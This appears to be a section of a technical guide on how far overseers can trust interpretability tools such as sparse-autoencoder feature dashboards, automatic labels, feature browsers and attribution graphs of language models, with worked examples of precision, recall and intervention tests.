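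Another panel shows samples from lower activation ranges. Readers can use them to check whether a guess based on the top texts holds for the rest of the feature's activations. For example, Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens that strongly activate the Arabic feature and 81% overall, but only 25% of those that barely activate it.

The activation histogram shows how many tokens activate the feature at each strength. This tells readers how unusual the top texts are, but not what the feature means, because the histogram contains no text. Bricken and colleagues also colored the bars by how Arabic the tokens were, which let readers test the label "Arabic script". This is rarely possible, because few labels are so easy to check by program. Bricken and colleagues give "text concerning fantasy games" as an example of a harder one.

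A list of promoted and suppressed tokens covers the feature's effect on the output. If d is the feature's direction and W is the set of weights that converts the model's final total into token scores, then, leaving out some rescaling,

change in token scores ≈ activation × Wd.

The list contains the tokens with the largest increases and decreases. For the Arabic feature, most of the promoted tokens are pieces of Arabic characters. The list shows which outputs the feature promotes directly, but not what later layers do with the feature. The direct effect may also be too weak to matter, or may occur only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues checked the feature's effect by ablation, setting it to zero in one short Arabic text. This made every Arabic token harder for the model to predict and a period easier to predict.

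The language model GPT-4o-mini writes the automatic labels on Neuronpedia's Gemma 2 dashboards. A label saves the reader time but adds no evidence, because it is only a guess based on texts already on the page.

Finally, a steering test adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × d.

Li and colleagues describe a user who tested a feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics" with a prompt about walking into a garden. Raising the feature's activation produced more botanical words, and suppressing it moved the text away from plants. This shows that the feature can influence what the model writes, at least for that prompt and at those strengths, which may be far higher than any that occur naturally. It doesn't show what activates the feature. The same user found that the feature was also strongly active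 on "plant" in the sense of a factory, which neither the label nor the garden prompt suggested.

### When every top text fits the label

Suppose a feature has the label "tennis", and all 20 of its top texts are about tennis. In a sample of one million tokens, the feature is active on 1,000, and 300 of those fit the label. Altogether, 600 tokens in the sample fit the label.

| | Fits "tennis" | Doesn't fit | Total |
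|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 300 | 998,700 | 999,000 |
| Total | 600 | 999,400 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the label. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of tokens fitting the label that activate the feature.

precision = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

recall = 300 / 600 = 50%

The top panel shows neither number. It contains only the strongest 2% of the feature's activations and none of the 300 tennis tokens on which the feature was inactive. An overseer who used the label to predict when the feature is active would wrongly expect 300 activations and miss 700 real ones. Predicting that the feature is never active would also produce 1,000 errors. Both predictions are correct for 99.9% of tokens, so the label would look excellent if judged by accuracy alone.

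Twenty active tokens picked at random would include only about six that fit the label, which would make the low precision obvious. A dashboard that shows equal numbers of texts from each activation range is more representative than one that shows only the top texts, but it still overrepresents strong activations if they are rare. Measuring recall requires collecting texts about tennis and checking whether each one activates the feature.

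Low precision matters less if the stray activations are weak. If the 300 tennis tokens have an average activation of 8 and the other 700 an average of 1, then tennis accounts for

(300 × 8) / (300 × 8 + 700 × 1) = 77%

of the feature's total activation. Bricken and colleagues make a similar argument about the Arabic feature, because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation. They consider the argument less secure for larger models. It also doesn't help an overseer who wants an alarm that goes off whenever the feature is active, since 700 of every 1,000 alarms would still be false.

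Low recall can result from the label or from the SAE. Bricken and colleagues found that the Arabic feature was inactive on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", because a different feature was active there. Another of their features responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Its activations had a correlation of only 0.38 with their test for base64. They attribute this mostly to the test, which also accepted a similar format that has its own feature, so a narrower description would have raised the recall without any change to the feature.

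### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label needs both high precision and high recall, but many common ways of scoring labels measure only one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
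|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Overlap is the number of pictures that fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. (Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

Researchers often evaluate a neuron's label by showing people the inputs that activate the neuron most and asking whether the label fits. A label that is too broad, such as "animal", would get a perfect score in this test.

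Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks on 18 methods for scoring labels, using neurons from image and language models. One check imitated a label that is too narrow by randomly removing half of the inputs that fit the correct label. The other imitated a label that is too broad by adding random inputs until twice as many fit. A useful score should fall in both checks. Only five methods passed, including overlap and ordinary correlation between the label and the activations. Methods that judged only the top examples never detected a label that was too broad.

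Adding random inputs to the top examples doesn't solve the problem. Correlation passed both checks when the researchers sampled inputs evenly, but it failed to detect broad labels when half the sample came from the top activations and half was random. The tennis feature shows why. Only 300 tokens in a million are about tennis and leave the feature inactive, so the chance that 25 random tokens include even one of them is about

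25 × 300 / 1,000,000 = 0.75%.

The test therefore needs texts that fit the label but might not activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated such texts by giving a language model 15 examples that activated a feature and asking it to write ten more like them. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They didn't include a label in the request. When they had tried adding automatically generated labels, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

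Most of the features tested in a very large SAE for Gemma 2 were sensitive. But of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. Although these features are few, an overseer can't tell from a high score which ones they are.

Generated texts might fail to activate a feature because they are poorly written, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the feature's real examples, without telling them where the generated texts came from. People rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. The failures therefore seem to reflect real gaps in what the features respond to.

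The study excluded features that were too rare or that stopped responding when the researchers shortened their example texts. This left only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features, so the results may not apply to the rest. Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity. One known cause is that a more specific feature, such as one for "short", can be active instead of a general one, such as "starts with S". An overseer who moves to a larger SAE to get more specific features may therefore find that the general ones have more unexplained exceptions.

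### One neuron with three apparent meanings

The top texts also depend on the collection they come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from Quora, the neuron was most active on sentences asking what a song means. On Wikipedia, its top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they were about someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case. Each list suggests a clear label, but that label is wrong for the other two collections.

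To test how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

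The most troubling result is that the top sentences for a random direction looked just as meaningful as those for a neuron, though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be close to one another and share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the top sentences for the same direction have a different topic in a different collection.

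BERT is old, and the experiment used neurons rather than SAE features, which may be more consistent. But dashboards don't usually include the remedy that Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, which is to test each interpretation on several collections of text. Neuronpedia's texts for Gemma 2 come from a single collection. Its variety should reduce the risk, but a reader can't see whether a feature seems to mean something else in, say, legal contracts.

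### Do high scores mean that a feature is informative?

Top texts can make a unit with several meanings look as if it had only one, so Bricken and colleagues sampled texts from the whole range of activations when they compared SAE features with neurons. In a blinded test, one of the researchers guessed what each feature or neuron represented and scored the guess out of 14. The score depended on how confident and specific the guess was and how well it fit both the activating texts and the promoted tokens.

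The researcher scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means the researcher typically couldn't form a guess about a neuron. Stronger activations fit the guesses better than weaker ones did.

The difference is so large that features are very probably easier to describe than neurons, at least in this small model. But one person, who had worked on the project, gave all the scores. The scores also measure whether a description seemed coherent, not whether it would help anyone predict the feature's activation on new text. The researchers tested prediction with a language model instead of a person. Using labels that Anthropic's Claude had written, the model was 74% accurate at picking out the tokens a feature promotes, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

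Automatic scores like these can be high even when there is little to learn about the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia research collection and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model labeled the features, then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those on which the feature was active.

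In many cases, the labels scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, and in the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the two sets of scores were hard to tell apart. A random model can't have learned anything about language, but it still processes the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to that word. When every token got new random numbers each time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

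The labels for the random models could still be accurate. Most of the features responded to only one token or a few, so a label such as "the word 'file'" could describe them correctly. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar contrast in their one-layer model. When they shuffled its weights, many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and most of the others made no sense to them. Heap and colleagues also found clearer differences between trained and random models when the models were smaller.

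A dashboard can show this problem, which an average score alone does not. If the same word is highlighted in every text, the feature may only detect that word. This is a good reason to read the texts even when a label has a high score.

### What people find when they check automatic labels

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features or more, so nobody can read every dashboard. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps experts check a sample by hand and then extends their judgments to the rest. For each feature, the tool shows 20 texts from four activation ranges, labels from three language models, and automatic scores for each label.

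Three interpretability researchers used it on 16,384 features from a Gemma 2 model. Each spent about two hours and gave a final verdict on between 85 and 106 features, and a program trained on their decisions classified the rest. By this method, the labels explained between 45% and 51% of the features well. Most of the remaining features went into a category called noisy activation, because the texts that activated them had no common pattern. If that is correct, better labels wouldn't help with these features.

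These percentages depend heavily on the program, which wasn't very accurate. To assess it, Kim and colleagues made a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had classified by hand. One of the researchers decided on the right category for each feature after reading a language model's suggestions. They measured agreement with macro-F1, a score of up to 1 that combines precision and recall for each of five categories and averages the results.

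| Who or what classified the features | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert plus the program | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, features classified by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The program's extension of one expert's judgments | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts recognized between 67% and 87% of the noisy features, while the automatic scores identified 10% and misclassified 58% as well explained. But the experts were also stricter with good labels, accepting between 55% and 75% of the features marked as well explained in the reference set, compared with 84% for the scores.

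Combining the experts helped mainly because their manual classifications replaced the program's, and majority voting made little difference. The reference set also reflects one person's view of the categories, so the scores measure agreement with that person, not with a known truth.

In the sessions, an expert found a fault that a single dashboard can't show. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's automatic label looked right on its own, and the expert noticed the gap only when the tool displayed the two features' texts together.

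They also suggest that labels affect how people read the texts. One expert read the labels first. When the labels described a feature as being about something missing, this expert looked for that idea in the texts, found few matches and rejected the labels, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict. The same happened with two other features. The other two experts formed their own idea from the texts before reading the labels, and neither had this problem. With only three people, the order of reading may not be the reason, but this would be easy to test by hiding the labels until people have written down a guess.

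### Satisfaction with feature browsers

DECODE is one of several visual systems for exploring features. Li and colleagues' ConceptViz lets users search for a concept, browse a map of features, and test a feature by typing text or steering the model. SAEfarer links features to a text classifier's errors. SAE Semantic Explorer, from *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), shows how features for related concepts are arranged.

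| System | People | Results reported | Accuracy measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptViz | 12 students | Average ratings from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, and comments | No |
| SAEfarer | 5 PhD students | Comments from interviews | No |
| SAE Semantic Explorer | None | Examples found by the researchers | No |
| DECODE | 3 researchers | Classifications and comments | Yes, against one researcher's judgments |

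None of these studies compared people who used the system with people who used a simpler display. Participants in the ConceptViz study had to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". This task could have tested their accuracy, but the study reports only ratings and comments. Participants agreed that the page of details helped them understand what features mean, with an average rating of 4.42. This is little evidence that they understood the features correctly, because ratings were only weakly related to understanding in earlier experiments with other explanations.

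The maps in these systems could also mislead people, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can separate similar features and put unrelated ones together. In an example from Yan and colleagues, two features related to music albums were each other's nearest neighbors in the original space, but the map distorted how close they were. The researchers add a network diagram that preserves more of these relationships. ConceptViz arranges features by the wording of their automatic labels, so a feature with a wrong label will also be in the wrong place on the map.

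A box where people can type their own text and see whether it activates the feature may be a dashboard's simplest and most promising function. One of the DECODE experts asked for this. Readers can use it to look for the near misses that a list of top texts leaves out. In a demonstration of ConceptViz, an expert looked at a feature that was active on the names of superheroes and tried other kinds of hero. The feature activated on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The expert concluded that it represents characters from entertainment franchises rather than heroes in general. This is one successful case, and the researchers haven't measured how often people think to test near misses like Hercules.

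## What can a reader conclude from a circuit diagram or attribution graph?

Researchers draw circuit diagrams and attribution graphs to show how features combine to produce an answer, which a feature dashboard can't show because it describes one feature at a time. Both are best read as hypotheses about how a model produced an output. Researchers can test parts of them by intervening on the model, but a graph depends on many choices by the person who draws it, and it leaves out some of what the model did. Nobody yet knows whether graphs make people better at judging a model.

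### Hand-drawn circuits

Chris Olah and colleagues described the idea of a circuit in 2020, in work on image classifiers published in the online journal *Distill*. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a circuit was originally defined as a part of a network, with directions in the activations as its nodes and the weights between them as its links. A simple circuit might connect units for wheels and windows to a unit for cars. Because the weights stay fixed after training, a diagram of such a circuit applies to every input.

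Language models are harder to draw, because attention moves information along different routes on different prompts. Researchers therefore began to use "circuit" more loosely, for a set of components whose importance they had estimated by intervening on them. A prominent example is a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a set of attention heads, some of which detect the repeated name while others copy the remaining name to the output.

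Researchers call a circuit like this faithful if disabling everything outside it doesn't change the model's behavior on a set of test prompts. But they usually find the circuit by averaging each component's importance over many prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes the model does the same computation on every prompt, which the usual procedure never tests. If a model worked out half the answers step by step and recalled the other half from memory, the average would mix the two, and the diagram might not describe what happened on any single prompt.

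### Building a graph for one prompt

An attribution graph avoids the averaging because it covers a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes it with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

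The researchers first build a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder's predictions for the outputs of the original model's MLPs. An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes the activations at one layer as input and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

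The predictions are imperfect. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the tokens that were easiest to predict. So for each prompt, they add a fixed correction at each layer and token to make up for the replacement's errors. They also hold the attention patterns and some rescaling factors at their values from the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though not necessarily by the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an approximation of a curve near one point, which is exact at that point but can be wrong farther away.

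The graph is a drawing of this corrected version. Besides the features active at each token position, it has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the likely next tokens, and the corrections, which appear as error nodes. An error node sends links to other nodes but receives none, and nobody can interpret it. The value of an edge is

edge = activation of the source × effective weight,

where the effective weight is the push that the source gives the target per unit of activation, added up over all the direct routes between them on this prompt.

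Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 6 and a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 2. Each has an effective weight of 0.5 on a "say Austin" feature, and multiplying activation by weight gives edges of 3 and 1. The incoming edges add up to the target's total input, so "say Austin" receives 4. If a source suppresses its target, the edge is negative. An edge shows only a direct effect, so a reader has to follow a path to see an effect that passes through other features.

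### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a program removes the less influential parts. It starts by converting the edges into each node to shares. Suppose the output "Austin" receives 6 from "say Austin", 3 directly from Texas and 1 directly from Dallas. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Texas also supplies three-quarters of the input to "say Austin", and "say a capital" supplies the rest. Adding up every path to the output gives

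influence of Texas = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75

influence of "say a capital" = 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

The program ignores signs in this calculation, so a feature that works against the answer can count as much as one that supports it. It then keeps the most influential nodes, enough to account for 80% of the total influence, and trims the edges in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph a manageable size.

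The results for four thresholds come from a prompt about a fictional International Advanced Security Group. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph.

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The 27-node version of the graph is much easier to follow, but it leaves out over 40% of the input to the nodes it shows.

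Once a graph has been computed, people do most of the work of interpreting it. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool for making and annotating these graphs. Its screen has four panes, which show the whole graph, the selected node's strongest links, that node's dashboard, and a smaller graph of the nodes the user has chosen to keep. The user labels the nodes and groups those that seem to do the same job into a "supernode". Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs of little use without an interface like this.

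How features are grouped depends on the prompt. One feature in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. It goes into the Texas group because only the Texas part matters for this prompt, but it might belong in a different group if the prompt were a legal question. Some groupings are looser. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

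The finished Dallas diagram has two main routes. Dallas features activate Texas features, which promote "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". The fuller graph also contains a shortcut, with direct links from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model works out the state first but also uses the shortcut.

| Step | What a program computes | What people choose |
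|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | The features | How many there are and how sparsely they activate |
| Nodes and edges | Activations and effective weights | The output to explain |
| Pruning | The influence of each node and edge | The thresholds |
| Labels | Example texts and promoted tokens | The wording |
| Supernodes | Links between the groups, once they exist | The members, and which groups to draw |
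| Interventions | The effects on features and output | The groups, strengths and layers |

The simplified diagram is the version most people see, and it involves the most human choices. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features indicating that a prompt is about arithmetic. They deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behavior the simplified diagrams account for, so the completeness scores in the first table don't apply to these diagrams.

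Labels can be wrong even when the subject is simple. Ameisen and colleagues studied two-digit addition, where they could check each feature against all 10,000 possible problems. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts alone. In one case, they had labeled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented only adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect the problem to be worse with vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

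### Testing the graph on the real model

Since the graph describes a stand-in for Claude, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. The model answered "Sacramento" when they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland.

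The swap is strong evidence that the model uses the Texas features to choose its answer on this prompt. The researchers also chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

Other results of such tests are less informative than they look. With attention held fixed, an intervention will almost certainly confirm a direct edge, because it measures nearly the same quantity the program used to calculate that edge. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is the effect further along the path. If the graph has a path from A to B to C, suppressing A will reduce B more or less automatically, but C may not fall. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

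Setting a group of features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues push the features to negative values that they would never normally have. They suspect this is necessary because their features capture only part of the mechanism. They also usually try the intervention on several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. These interventions can confirm that a group of features pushes the answer in the expected direction, but they are weak evidence that the sizes of the edges are right.

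In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the effect on later features. The influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, which is fairly high. They also disturbed the original model and its stand-in in the same way and compared the responses. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew with every further layer, so a reader can trust short paths more than long ones.

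A result that fits a simple explanation can also be a coincidence. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit of the sum and others compute its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Claude answer 98. From that result alone, a reader would probably have concluded that Claude had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But that explanation predicts that suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 would give 92, from 6 and 6, and Claude answered 91.

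### What the graph leaves out

The biggest omission from an attribution graph is why attention moved information from one place to another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. In the graph, a feature for text that follows "(b)" leads to the answer "B". But a reader can't tell from the graph how the model recognized 1945 as the right year, because the model did that through attention. According to Hanna and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues began to address this omission in 2025 by adding features for attention.

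The standard attribution graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the model's answer. When someone asks Claude about a person, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. If Claude wrongly treats a name as familiar, it can invent an answer because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph doesn't show them. Researchers can find these features by comparing two prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, but they have to suspect the cause already to know which prompts to compare.

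Sometimes error nodes take up most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder probably did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. Overseers will often care most about unusual inputs like this one.

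If an attribution graph has no feature for a concept, the model may still have used that concept. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes can be active before the second line begins, which suggests planning. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

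A graph also applies to only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Two graphs can therefore have different features even if the model is doing the same thing in both cases, and a reader who compares them may infer a difference in mechanism that doesn't exist.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their own impression, and they built the method. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They report that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. They also warn against treating a graph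 with nothing alarming in it as reassurance, because the method could easily have missed the problem.

### When an intervention changes which features are active

Many readers will use a graph to predict what would happen if someone removed a feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that subtracting the feature's edges from the nodes they lead to can give a badly wrong prediction, because removing one feature can change which other features are active.

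Li mainly studied TopK SAEs, which score every feature and keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and features A, B and C score 5.0, 4.0 and 3.9. It keeps A and B, and C has an activation of zero. A researcher then removes a feature at the previous layer, which lowers B's score to 3.8.

| Feature | Score before | Activation before | Score after | Prediction from the standard graph | Actual activation after |
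|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| C | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |

After the intervention, B switches off and C switches on. Someone using the standard graph would predict only that B gets slightly weaker, because the graph keeps the features that were active before the intervention and only adjusts their values.

To see how common this is, Li set single features to zero in five public pairs of SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small research models. In 74% to 89% of cases, this changed which features the SAE at the next layer selected. When Li reduced a feature's activation by only 10%, the selection changed in 19% to 25% of cases.

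Li proposes a corrected graph that predicts the new score of every feature, including inactive ones, then selects the highest-scoring features again. On one Pythia-70M pair, this cut the median error in predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

The better predictions of features did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li tested this on one task, in which the model chooses the verb form that agrees with the subject. Each method had to predict how an intervention would change the score of the correct form minus the score of the incorrect one.

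| Prediction method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Assume no change | 0.237 |
| Corrected graph | 0.285 |

The three-feature example helps explain why. Replacing B with C looks like a large change, but the model's own activations may have moved only a little. Most of the apparent change then comes from the SAE using a different feature to represent nearly the same state, and its reconstruction error shifts to offset the difference. Li's test kept the old reconstruction error, so the corrected graph predicted too large an effect.

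An overseer should therefore be wary of saying that an intervention "turned on" a feature, since the model may hardly have changed. On this evidence, the corrected graph is better for predicting which features will be active, and the standard one is better for predicting the answer. For a single intervention, it is simpler to run the model again and see what happens. In Li's timings on a fast graphics processor, this took less than a third as long as using the corrected graph.

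These results may not carry over to the graphs of Claude. In Anthropic's transcoders, each feature becomes active when its input exceeds its own threshold, so the number of active features isn't fixed. Features can still switch on or off suddenly near the threshold, but Li did not measure how often that happens. In a pair of SAEs that keep every feature with a positive score, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the total change in activations, and the standard graph was fairly accurate. The output test also covered only one task and one pair of SAEs.

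### Several circuits for one behavior

Even if a circuit passes every test, a different one might pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to try every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

There is more than one way to compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1:

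(A or B) and not (A and B).

Or it could check for each of the two acceptable cases:

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

Both give the same answer for every input, so only looking inside a network could show which one it uses. Méloux and colleagues removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. For each circuit, they then found an average of about 536 ways to interpret the neurons as logical steps. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another.

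As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less unused capacity. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one, because several were equally simple.

Nobody can run this kind of exhaustive search on a large language model, and a model that has to do thousands of things may allow fewer alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could disappear at that scale, but say someone would have to show that it does. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

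Some readers may not need a unique explanation. If an engineer can reliably change a model's answer by suppressing one group of features, it may not matter that suppressing another group would also have worked. Uniqueness matters more to an auditor who wants to know whether a model refused a request because of its danger or because of a particular word in it. Two circuits could fit the tested prompts equally well but support different explanations of the refusal.

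### From an effect to a mechanism

Researchers often describe a circuit as the mechanism behind a behavior when their evidence supports a weaker claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, distinguishes observations and interventions from counterfactual claims, which are about what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. A counterfactual claim needs more support than an observation or an average effect over many prompts. Joshi and colleagues say that if a behavior disappears when researchers disable a circuit, this establishes the effect of that change on the prompts tested, "not yet a unique localisation".

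The same reasoning gives a rough guide to reading the Dallas graph:

| Conclusion | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Texas features were active on this prompt | A record of the activations |
| They affect the answer to this prompt | Suppressing them or swapping in another state |
| The answer depends entirely on them | Ruling out other routes, such as the shortcut from Dallas |
| The model answers other questions about capitals this way | The same tests on many such questions |
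| No other description fits equally well | A comparison with rival explanations |

Lindsey and colleagues have good evidence for the first two claims. Their graph contradicts the third, since it includes the shortcut. A graph of one prompt can't provide the evidence needed for the remaining two.

Even a successful intervention can mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who changed a model's activations along the direction that seemed to represent a feature and got the expected change in behavior. They got the same change by activating a direction at right angles to it, so the first result did not prove that they had found the right direction.

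Lin and Liu want researchers to list the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists often do. For patching, one assumption is that the intervention doesn't activate a previously inactive pathway. They read ten well-known papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. In five of the ten, the researchers treated a good score on a test such as faithfulness as if it established the cause.

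Lin and Liu picked this small sample by hand, and only one person coded it. A second check of 30 papers also found no such section, but the coders had only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. The audit shows that prominent papers can leave these assumptions unstated, but not how common this is.

### Letting language models label the graph

Grouping and labeling take so much time that several teams have tried to automate them. *ADAG* (2026) does this for graphs of individual neurons. It groups neurons that have similar inputs and similar effects, then has language models write and score the descriptions.

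In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, writes a description of each feature in a graph of Gemma 2, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph. Patel and colleagues used two tests to compare the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

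| Groups made by | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, given the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random selection | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

By these measures, the automatic groups are at least as coherent as the human ones. But the tests don't measure how often the software and the people put the same features together. They also rely on judgments by GPT-5 mini, which may favor groups whose descriptions use similar words. The model wasn't given the links between features or their positions in the prompt. People sometimes group different-looking features because they play the same role in the graph, and these tests would count that against them.

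A second test comes closer to checking against a known answer. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, each with a state or country as the missing step. Their method produced a group of features for that step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the features were in the graph but the software missed them. Suppressing the groups it found made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the separate routes researchers already knew about.

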